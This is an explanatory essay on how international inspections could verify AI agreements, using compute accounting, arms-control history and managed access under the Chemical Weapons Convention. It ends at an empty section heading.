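# Managed access and the protection of secrets in international inspections of AI computing

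## What inspectors would check under an AI agreement

An international agreement on AI would place limits or reporting duties on the most powerful AI systems, and each signatory would want to know whether the others were complying. Most proposals focus on checking hardware, because advanced AI depends on large numbers of specialised chips, housed in data centres that have heavy power and cooling equipment and that inspectors can visit. These data centres also hold commercial and military secrets that their owners will not show to a rival. No agreement with on-site AI inspections was in force in early December 2026. Researchers have proposed several, drawing many of their methods from chemical and nuclear inspections, which have been carried out for decades.

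### Chips, clusters and computation

An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. The models that run on these chips consist mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its weights. The software runs the model on examples or practice tasks, measures how far the output falls short, shifts the weights slightly and repeats the process. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers.

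One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so engineers link thousands of them into a cluster that can work on a single task. A cluster's workload is whatever it is running at a given moment, which may be training, inference or non-AI computing such as a weather simulation. An operator can switch between workloads by changing the software, and a visitor would see little difference.

The amount of calculation in a training run, known as "compute", is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip can do per second, times the share of that speed the software achieves, times the number of seconds. If 5,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, ran at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, they would do 5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would do the same in four and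 a half days. To work out the total, an inspector therefore needs the number of chips and some record of what they did and for how long.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND and others, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define "large-scale" compute use as the amount that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over multiple months. They deliberately leave the figure loose because today's industrial chip may later be a consumer chip. They suggest that governments might set the threshold much higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, since the leading developers were already near that scale in early 2025. Their scheme excludes any use below the threshold. This spares ordinary businesses and home computers from inspection, but it also misses small deployments of a powerful model, which might still be dangerous.

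Baker and colleagues argue that states can account for compute, in the form of AI chips, with less intrusion than for any of the alternatives. Electricity has too many other uses, and a stolen algorithm or set of weights fits on a disk. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay by the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, adds that a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished and in use.

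Compute is also an imperfect stand-in for what governments worry about. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a run that stays under a fixed threshold may in time produce a model the threshold was meant to catch. Daley also points to reasoning models, which can gain new abilities from extra computation at inference without a new training run. He concludes that training compute is defensible as a warning sign in the near term but will need revision. Baker and colleagues similarly conclude that verification can help governments monitor frontier development and give them time to prepare defences, but probably cannot hold back a given capability forever.

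A more basic objection, from an essay published by NIPP, a defence-policy institute in Virginia, is that it is a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. On this view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and the contest over it is between industrial bases for compute, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a strong objection to any treaty that tried to cap "AI" as such, but a weaker one to counting chips, since chips are physical objects and the essay itself lists compute as an input. It also gives a reason to expect reluctance, because a state that regards its stock of chips as industrial strength may not want a rival to audit it.

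### Three claims an inspector may have to confirm

These inspections start with a declaration in which the host, the state or firm whose site is being inspected, says what it has and what it does. The inspector, which may be a rival government or an international body, checks the host's compliance. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, organisations with large clusters would declare what they own and how they use it, and the inspector would test whether those declarations are accurate and complete.

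Suppose a firm declares one data centre with 10,000 AI chips, all of them running a chatbot for customers. It could be lying in three ways. The building might hold 14,000 chips. The 10,000 chips might spend their nights training a new model. Or the firm might own a second data centre that it never mentioned. So an inspector may have to confirm that

1. a declared site holds the declared number of chips,
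2. the chips there do only the declared kinds of work, and
3. no undeclared site exists.

Inspectors can settle the first two claims by visiting a known building, and those claims are the subject here. Detecting hidden sites requires other methods, such as satellite images, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. A reliable count of chips at every declared site also helps, because it helps show whether any have been moved elsewhere.

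Leaving out the third claim weakens the whole system of checks, because a host that means to cheat will pick the route on which it is least likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues point out that such a system is therefore about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch a false chip count nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only twice in ten, a cheating host would do better to build the hidden data centre, and the chance of detection would be about 20 per cent however good the site visits were.

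The second claim requires that the declared work happened as the host described it and that nothing else ran on the chips alongside it. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate problems and add a third, which is that a host may declare its work truthfully and still break the rules, for instance by openly listing training data that contains prohibited biological sequences. How much an inspector must learn about a workload therefore depends on what the agreement forbids. If the agreement only requires large training runs to be declared, the inspector needs to know the kind of work and its size, but if its rules concern what a model can do, somebody has to test the model.

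The two kinds of declaration also differ in how much harm a leak would do. A list of sites and chip numbers is sensitive, though Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The full declaration of use they describe would include model weights, training data and code, which are most of what is worth stealing from an AI company. Under their proposal, nobody would read it directly. The host would submit it through secure equipment that releases very little information, perhaps only a finding of compliance.

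### A reference case: declared training runs

Proposals differ widely in what they would forbid. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training until development can continue without catastrophic risk. Daley asks for less and usefully specifies who would do what.

In his case the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. A run above that threshold is forbidden unless its owner declares it and accepts monitoring. Both countries go on building AI with no ceiling on capability, but each gets warning of what the other is about to do.

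National law in each country would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any later tampering. The two governments would jointly run a technical secretariat, which would receive narrowly specified reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a breach, the secretariat could request managed access to the site. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

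Managed access is negotiated, limited entry that lets a host hide unrelated secrets while still showing that it complies. The most detailed rules for it are in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections of working chemical plants.

An inspector inside the building may still need a measurement whose raw data would reveal a secret. Nuclear scientists devised the information barrier for this problem. It is equipment that takes the measurement but shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. They originally designed it so that one state could confirm that an object was a nuclear warhead without learning the warhead's design.

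Daley assumes, without trying to prove it, that Washington and Beijing would want such a bargain. Warning is worth having if both sides expect to keep developing AI, if neither thinks a small lead will turn into a lasting monopoly, and if a sudden emergency race would harm them more than secrecy helps them. If a large lead in AI would be decisive, the country in front has little reason to sign. He admits that considering only two countries is a simplification, since a real system would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services.

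Detection also has to be fast. In Daley's account, a system that catches a forbidden run only after somebody has trained the model and copied it provides information but no warning. If 100,000 chips can do in under a week what 5,000 do in three months, a secretariat that takes two weeks to negotiate entry may arrive after the run has finished, unless it has set the threshold so high that even the largest clusters need months to reach it. Inspectors would therefore have to rely heavily on records that the host keeps continuously, and use visits to check them.

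### Civilian safeguards and arms control

Writers on AI often cite "nuclear inspections" as a model, and they may mean either of two things. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (Panda 2026), calls these intra-state and inter-state verification. Intra-state verification is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian and tries to detect in good time any diversion of enough material for weapons. Inter-state verification is arms control, in which rival states agree on limits for their weapons and on a protocol for checking each other. It has no standard form. Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of US and Soviet missiles, were extremely intrusive, while the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works entirely from a distance.

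Daley's case has features of both arms control and IAEA safeguards. The bargain is between rivals, as in arms control. But many of the sites would belong to private companies, and a standing secretariat would do the checking, much as the IAEA does, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union sent their own national teams. This mixture causes trouble because the IAEA's question makes sense only if a state can separate its civilian programme from its military one. Daley notes that a single AI cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so a host that lets inspectors check the first two may expose the others.

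Panda and McKeon think that technology has sometimes limited nuclear verification but that the main obstacles were political, both domestic and international. They expect the same for AI. The technology is not ready either. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they describe needs special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, trusted by both sides, to analyse the sensitive data. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but they expect a determined state to get round the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research on them is much further advanced.

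### The diplomatic position in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, governments have discussed testing AI models but have hardly mentioned visits to data centres. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

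The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Developers who signed it promised to support evaluation of their models by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories also named verification among the areas that urgently need results. But testing how a model behaves is a different job from counting chips, and no signatory undertook to declare training runs or admit foreign inspectors. The official list has nine governments and nine companies, though Stanciuc (2026) counted six and ten in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The United States and China, the two parties to Daley's bargain, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

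Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that states needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", which is closer to the language of inspection but still a request.

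Washington and Beijing have dealt with each other directly on narrower matters. After a summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Eight days later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump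 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

That pledge would be poorly suited to inspection anyway, because it concerns who takes a decision in a military operation, and an inspector in a data centre would have nothing to count. Harack and colleagues also expect severe political obstacles to any detailed regulation of AI in weapons. Chips can be counted, but the United States was meanwhile relying on export restrictions. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, its Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres, AsiaOne reported. Baker and colleagues had suggested that verified limits on use could one day replace some sweeping export bans and let American companies sell more. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the known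 unresolved issue.

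## Deciding what inspectors must learn and what stays hidden

Before anyone can design an inspection, the two governments must agree on how much it may reveal. The inspector needs to see enough to be confident that the host is complying, but some of what it sees may help it in a later contest with the host. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this conflict is the main reason rivals so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

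### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms races are expensive, and two states could in principle negotiate the same balance of power and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can open its territory to the other side. They argue that states refuse because inspectors who come to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. A CIA report from 1951 already used the word "collateral" for such by-products. Collateral information here means anything an inspector learns beyond whether the state is complying.

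In their model, one state may secretly arm while the other monitors it. Monitoring must first be good enough that cheating does not pay. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, this requires

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that monitors detect it if it has not yet succeeded, G is the gain from success, k is the cost of trying, and S is the value that the deal creates and that the cheat stands to lose. Suppose λ is 10 per cent, S is 10 and k is 1. If G is 50, monitors must catch at least a third of attempts. If G is 100, they must catch about 89 per cent.

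Security sets a ceiling. Once inspections reveal too much, the inspecting state does better by using the information against the host than by keeping the deal, and a host that foresees this keeps its doors shut. A deal that depends on inspections is therefore possible only if

lowest τ that deters cheating ≤ highest τ that is safe for the host.

If the host in the example could safely allow a detection rate of up to 60 per cent, the two states could make the first deal but not the second. If inspections revealed no collateral information, there would be no ceiling on the detection rate, and in the model some deal would always exist, however strong the temptation to cheat. Hiding unrelated secrets can therefore make an agreement possible when better detection alone could not.

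Inspecting AI looks difficult for two reasons. A forbidden training run might succeed quickly and bring a large advantage, so an agreement needs a higher detection rate. Coe and Vaynman also expect trouble wherever a restricted activity resembles a civilian one or shares a site with other secrets, and both may be true of a data centre. However, they reason that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a small violation matters less. For a similar reason, Daley's bargain over declared training runs could probably tolerate weaker inspections than a cap on capability.

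### Where the trade-off has blocked agreements

The starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of his Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and keeping Saddam alive. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents. On captured tapes, his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

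Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, and spies could watch the shipyard, so no country had to admit inspectors. An aircraft factory could switch from civil to military production, so a limit on air forces would have required inspectors inside the factories. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

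Two Cold War negotiations come closer to a controlled comparison. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected and American officials privately disliked too. The later SALT I talks on similar limits succeeded because satellites could by then count launchers without Soviet help. The negotiators also limited silos and submarines instead of missiles, which satellites could not reliably detect.

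Satellites alone could not verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty because the missiles moved on trucks. The United States first proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time. Officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America, where even a breakfast cereal factory would have been open to inspection. The final arrangement, which Coe and Vaynman document in an online appendix, included an X-ray scanner at the gate of one Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages, so the scanner measured the second stage through the closed canister, which was enough to tell them apart. Soviet officials later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the agreed size.

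These cases fit the theory well, but the evidence on Soviet motives is thin. Few internal Soviet discussions are available, and much of the record consists of American analysts' interpretations of Soviet intentions. Coe and Vaynman also report that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the spending a safer form of inspection would have prevented.

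Other scholars think domestic politics matters more. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagree about whether monitoring is good enough, and that without the trade-off a government could accept whatever level of monitoring satisfied its hawks. The missile treaty does not fit this reply well. The secrets at stake had changed little, but Soviet leaders dropped their objection to inspections partly because the Politburo stopped accepting the army's view of those secrets. It concluded that the generals were hiding waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would embarrass the army but barely affect the balance of power.

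Vaynman's later book gives domestic upheaval a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make a deal possible. A War on the Rocks analysis that looks beyond the US-Russian record finds that states can reach arms control agreements in tense times as well as calm ones, though it agrees that they must balance transparency against secrecy. This trade-off does seem to constrain agreements, but how much depends partly on who is in power and whom they believe.

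### Three inspections or seven

In the nuclear test ban talks, this constraint led to a dispute over how many inspections to allow each year. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. TIME's *world test ban chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three visits a year, while the United States suggested 20. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its proposal, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union was again suggesting two or three.

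Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not the findings of seismologists. The Soviet worry was still plausible. According to a secret American paper from 1963 that Coe and Vaynman cite, Moscow's main concern was military, since access to its territory might give the United States more information about targets.

But fear of spying does not easily explain a deadlock over a difference of four visits a year. Moscow had accepted that foreigners would see some sensitive ground when it offered three visits. How much inspectors learned would depend at least as much on where they could go and what they could carry as on the number of visits, and the two sides had not settled those procedures either. The gap narrowed further in April, when the West offered about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year,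 according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report of the time. On 15 July Khrushchev told the American and British envoys that he would permit no inspections, according to a telegram quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

The treaty signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground tests, which would have needed inspectors. The National Security Archive notes that underground testing then became routine. An AI agreement that exempted military clusters because nobody would open them to inspectors would similarly encourage states to move restricted work into those clusters.

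### Whether better analysis makes agreement harder

Daley argues that AI makes the old difficulties reinforce one another. A host that fears what an inspector might infer hands over less data, which leaves the inspector less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the host more fearful. He thinks better software does not break this cycle, because the same analysis that detects a forbidden training run also finds more collateral information. A series of routine compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Someone who combined those reports with satellite images and data on power use and hiring might work out when the laboratory's next model was due. The inspector can also store the data and analyse them years later with better tools.

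Vaynman (2021) had made a more general version of this argument in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. She argues that a new technology's effect on arms control depends on how well it lets a state monitor without the host's help, how far it allows demonstrable control over information, and how it affects concealment.

Daley claims that better monitoring can make agreement harder, and history does not support a stronger claim. Satellites, for example, made SALT I possible. The factory scanner gave the Americans more assurance while exposing less than the inspections they had first proposed, because its designers built it to answer a single question. More detailed measurements are more likely to expose secrets. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that the spectra from some nuclear measurements hold so much data that it is hard to prove they contain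 nothing sensitive. Raw power readings from a data centre would raise the same problem, since a chip's electrical signals can reveal parts of a model's design.

Whether the claim holds therefore depends on what leaves the site. If inspectors take home raw recordings, better software may find more in them every year. If they take home only a single yes-or-no answer, no software can extract more than that from it, and better analysis on the host's side of the barrier improves detection without exposing anything further. An article in Lawfare describes an experiment in which each party had data it did not want the other to see, and notes that one technology of this kind is already available in Nvidia's recent AI chips.

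Even a narrow answer can reveal a secret when the inspector combines it with other information, and sometimes the question itself reveals the secret. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a hidden system meets a public specification. The proof reveals nothing else about the system, but if only one possible system fits the specification, anyone who can check the proof could in principle reconstruct the system. A treaty that published a very detailed description of a permitted training run would have this flaw.

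Daley proposes "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment and institutions should separate the finding on whether the host complied from everything else. The host should also be able to check what the inspector collected, kept and passed on. Daley mentions recent work that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but regards it as conjecture that a whole monitoring system could do the same against a hostile state.

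The political half of his argument is harder to answer with engineering, because a senator who dislikes the treaty may reject an answer that satisfies the engineers. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. The AI equivalent might be a training run split among many small sites.

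### Secrets in a data centre and who would want them

A rival company and a rival air force would want different things from the same building.

- A competitor with stolen model weights could run the model at once without paying to train it. The code and training data would help it build the next one, and a hostile state could search all three for weaknesses to exploit.
- Usage records contain customers' data as well as business secrets, as *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* points out. Another cloud company would learn whose business to pursue, and an intelligence service would learn whom to watch.
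- From chip numbers and network layout, Daley expects a monitor to learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Serial numbers might also lead an export-control agency to the supplier who let the chips through.
- The mere presence of military work at a commercial site is useful to an adversary, and its size and timing could hint at an operation in preparation.
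- Power feeds, cooling plant and guard posts matter to saboteurs and to anyone choosing targets for missiles. An operator can change a password in a minute but may need years to move a substation.

The host is often both a company and its government. The company would worry most about its model weights and customers, and the government about military work and vulnerabilities. Because the government negotiates, the company's secrets are easier to trade away than the government's own unless companies have a say.

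Coe and Vaynman suggest giving access to a third party that reports only whether the host is complying. Both sides must then trust it to report violations and to keep spies out, which the inspectors in Iraq failed to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would instead have its technical body pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, so that each could judge compliance itself. That removes the worry that the body might suppress evidence, but a host must then hide from the body anything it wants to hide from either government.

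Hosts can also limit what there is to see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) encourages them to build AI data centres apart from other data centres and sensitive military sites, which in Coe and Vaynman's terms increases how much monitoring they can safely allow. This would do little for AI clusters that already share a site with either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would confine visits to the largest clusters and suggests that inspectors there might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks. In the most extreme case, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hypothetical government or military data centres with no outside network connection, from which only minimal statements of compliance would ever leave.

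### The least evidence for each claim

For each claim an inspector may have to confirm, negotiators can ask what minimum evidence would settle it and what else that evidence would reveal.

| Claim | Least evidence that would confirm it | Collateral information |
|---|---|---|
| The site holds the declared number of chips | A pass or fail on a count of randomly chosen racks | Chip models, suppliers and layout, if inspectors enter the halls |
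| The site holds no more chips than an agreed limit | One yes or no | At most one bit about its size |
| No training run above the limit took place | One yes or no, worked out from full usage records that the inspector never sees | The pace of work, if the timing of answers varies with it |
| A declared training run happened as described | A pass or fail from rerunning random parts of it on a sealed computer | Model design, code and data, if the computer leaks |
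| Nothing else ran on the chips | A yes or no on whether declared work accounts for all their time | The existence of secret work, if the answer is no |
| The building has no hidden rooms | A walk through the building with its plans | Positions of power, cooling and guards |
| No undeclared site exists | No single observation; satellite images, suppliers' records and whistleblowers, then visits to suspect places | Other secret installations, and the inspecting side's own sources |

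The row about hidden rooms follows design information verification, an IAEA practice that Baker and colleagues would extend to data centres. For undeclared sites, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure and anonymous channels for whistleblowers. It warns that AI research is harder to detect than the activities older treaties covered, because it needs relatively few chips.

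The row about other work may be the most troublesome. A host with a secret military project on a shared cluster cannot account for all the chips' time without revealing that undisclosed work exists, even if the agreement permits the project. The host would have to move the project elsewhere or negotiate a category of undescribed work with a cap on its size. That category would also be the obvious place to hide a forbidden training run, so the cap would have to apply to the total across all sites and over time, and be well below the training threshold.

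### How much a yes or no gives away

Negotiators can measure a leak in bits, the unit used in information theory. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a site may hold up to 1,000,000 chips, counted in thousands. An inspector who considers all 1,000 possible sizes equally likely would gain log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, from the exact figure. Learning only whether the site holds more than 500,000 chips would give the inspector one bit, or about half a bit on average if the inspector was already 90 per cent sure of the answer.

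If the host has openly declared 412,000 chips, a pass only confirms that number, and there is little left to hide. Threshold questions, with a yes-or-no answer, are useful when the number is secret. That answer is enough if an agreement only needs assurance that a site is too small for a certain kind of training run.

The inspector could work out the site's size by asking more questions, though. If the site holds more than 500,000 chips, the inspector can ask whether it holds more than 750,000 and, if it doesn't, whether it holds more than 625,000. Each answer halves the range, so three answers narrow the size to within 125,000 chips, and ten narrow it to within about 1,000. An inspector who could choose one threshold a year would have that precise an estimate within a decade if the site didn't change.

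The obvious defence is to limit the number of questions. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) does this in a system where an AI auditor on a sealed computer examines private data and may reply only true, false, unsure or error. Each reply carries at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits per session. That is far too little to reconstruct a model's weights or a 256-bit encryption key, but it is enough to reveal chip counts. Even if the auditor only ever replied true or false, 40 answers could reveal the exact chip counts of four such sites, at ten bits each. The number of bits also doesn't measure how valuable the information is. Whether a site does military work is a single bit, and a host might guard it more closely than the chip count.

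The limit on questions therefore has to be low enough to protect the smallest secret worth keeping, and the agreement should also fix the thresholds that inspectors can ask about. If they may ask only whether a site holds more than 500,000 chips, they learn no more by asking ten times than by asking once, unless the site's chip count has crossed that threshold between questions.

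## How managed access works under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Engineers can build equipment that gives only a yes-or-no answer, but an inspector who walks through a building sees everything the host has not covered up. Diplomats faced this problem when they negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reports that many people expected the treaty to put more confidential information at risk than any earlier arms control agreement.

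Under the treaty, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects plants that states have declared. A state that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection at any site on the other's territory, declared or not. During the negotiations, one proposal would have made these inspections compulsory "anywhere, at any time and without delay". Some states, particularly non-aligned ones, feared that inspectors would learn their secrets, and by 1991 the United States was leaning towards a limited right of refusal. The compromise was managed access, under which the host cannot refuse the inspection but can negotiate what the inspectors see.

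### From the request to the gate

Part X of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, gives the procedure and its deadlines.

A state that suspects a breach sends a request to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council, which has 41 member states. In the request, the state names the country and the point of entry, describes the size and type of the site, and explains which rule it suspects the host has broken and why. The director-general acknowledges the request within an hour. According to the proceedings of an expert workshop, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection and needs a three-quarters majority to do so. That is 31 votes.

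The host learns which site the team will visit at least 12 hours before the team lands. No inspector may be a national of the accusing or accused state. The accuser may send an observer, who can go only as far into the site as the host allows, but the inspectors must keep the observer informed of what they find. The host therefore has to assume that its accuser will hear about anything the inspectors notice.

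The two sides then settle the perimeter, the line around the area under inspection. The accuser's proposed line must run at least ten metres outside any building or security fence. The host may propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole of the original area. The host might want a wider line to keep inspectors further from a sensitive building, because they may take air, soil and waste-water samples in a 50-metre band outside the perimeter while they wait.

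The host first keeps its own record of every vehicle that leaves the site, using traffic logs, photographs or video. When the inspectors reach the perimeter, they take over exit monitoring and may search departing vehicles under managed access, but not people or their private cars. A lorry carrying a chemical reactor would therefore have trouble getting out, but an employee could probably leave with a flask.

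Before the inspectors enter, the host briefs them on safety and layout and gives them a scale map. The host may also point out areas, documents and equipment that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the suspicion. The inspectors then write a plan covering where they want to go and whether they will split into groups. At an undeclared site, the deadlines are as follows.

| Hours after the team lands | What must have happened by then |
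|---|---|
| 12 hours before landing | The host has learned which site the team will inspect |
| 12 | The host has started recording vehicles that leave |
| 24 | The host has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed a wider one |
| 36 | The host has brought the team to the perimeter |
| 108 | The host has let the team inside the requested perimeter |
| 192 | The inspection has ended, after at most 84 hours inside, unless the host agreed to more |

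The gap between 36 and 108 hours gives the two sides up to 72 hours to negotiate the perimeter. If they don't agree by then, the host's wider perimeter becomes final, but the host must still give inspectors access to the original area.

A host can therefore keep inspectors outside for five days after it learns where they are going. At most declared plants the limit is about 39 hours: 12 hours' notice, 24 hours to reach the perimeter and three hours for the briefing and plan. Five days may be tolerable when the evidence is a production line with residues in its pipes and drains, but it would be less so for AI. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could finish its training run in 108 hours, and an operator can delete files without sending a vehicle through the gate.

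### What the host may cover up

The host may protect anything sensitive that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. Part X lists seven measures and leaves room for others.

- Staff may remove sensitive papers from offices. A plant manager might lock away contracts and price lists before the team arrives.
- They may shroud displays, stores and equipment. On an air base, a tarpaulin could hide the shape of a new missile.
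- They may shroud individual sensitive items, such as computers and electronic systems. A radar workshop could cover its circuit boards and leave the rest of the room in view.
- They may log off computers and turn off devices that show data. Temperatures and pressures on a control-room screen might tell a chemist how a firm makes its best-selling product.
- The host may restrict the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of listed chemicals and the substances they break down into. Inspectors at a pesticide factory would learn that a sample contained no nerve agent, but they would not learn the recipe for the pesticide.
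- It may offer random selective access, in which inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings. A depot with 40 similar bunkers might open any eight. The host can apply the same method to the contents of one building.
- In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. One of them could enter a code room, check that it contained no chemical equipment and report back to the others.

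The restriction on samples comes closest to an information barrier, because people see only an agreed result. The instrument still measures more than that, so the host has to trust whatever hides the rest.

Random selective access protects secrets by leaving most doors shut, and it works as a check because the host cannot know which doors the inspectors will choose. How well it works depends on how much the host is hiding. If one of the 40 bunkers held chemical shells, inspectors who opened eight would find it one time in five. If five bunkers held shells, the chance of finding at least one of them would be

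1 − (35/40 × 34/39 × … × 28/33) ≈ 69 per cent.

The method is therefore much better at finding a large stockpile than a small one, and a host with a single illegal bunker might accept the risk.

### What the host owes in return

On their own, these measures would let a state hide a weapons plant. The treaty therefore requires the host to allow "the greatest degree of access" consistent with any constitutional limits on searches and its duties towards property owners. The host may also protect national security, but it may not use any of these provisions to conceal a breach.

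When the host gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the suspicion by other means. This duty applies to each covered object, closed building and unsearched vehicle. The treaty suggests lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. If inspectors suspected that a covered tank was a chemical reactor, the host might uncover its base to show that no pipes led into it, or offer a sample from the nearest drain.

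This problem was easier under earlier treaties because the weapons they limited were large. Greco explains that under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the host could show that a covered object was not a banned missile by uncovering part of it, measuring it or weighing it. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe let escorts keep a container closed if any of its dimensions was under two metres, presumably because a tank would not fit. But a dangerous amount of nerve agent fits in a desk drawer, so a chemical inspector cannot rule out a closed container just by measuring it.

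The inspectors, for their part, must start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, avoid seeking unrelated information and discard any irrelevant material they collect.

The weak point is that the treaty does not define "reasonable". A host with a real military secret and a host with an illegal laboratory may make inspectors the same offer at a locked door, and nobody on the site has the authority to decide whether that offer is good enough. The inspectors can only record the disagreement in their report, which must assess how much access and cooperation they received and whether it was enough for them to do their job. The accusing government and the Executive Council receive a preliminary version soon after the inspectors return, so a host that keeps a door shut has to expect other governments to ask why.

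### Routine inspections and facility agreements

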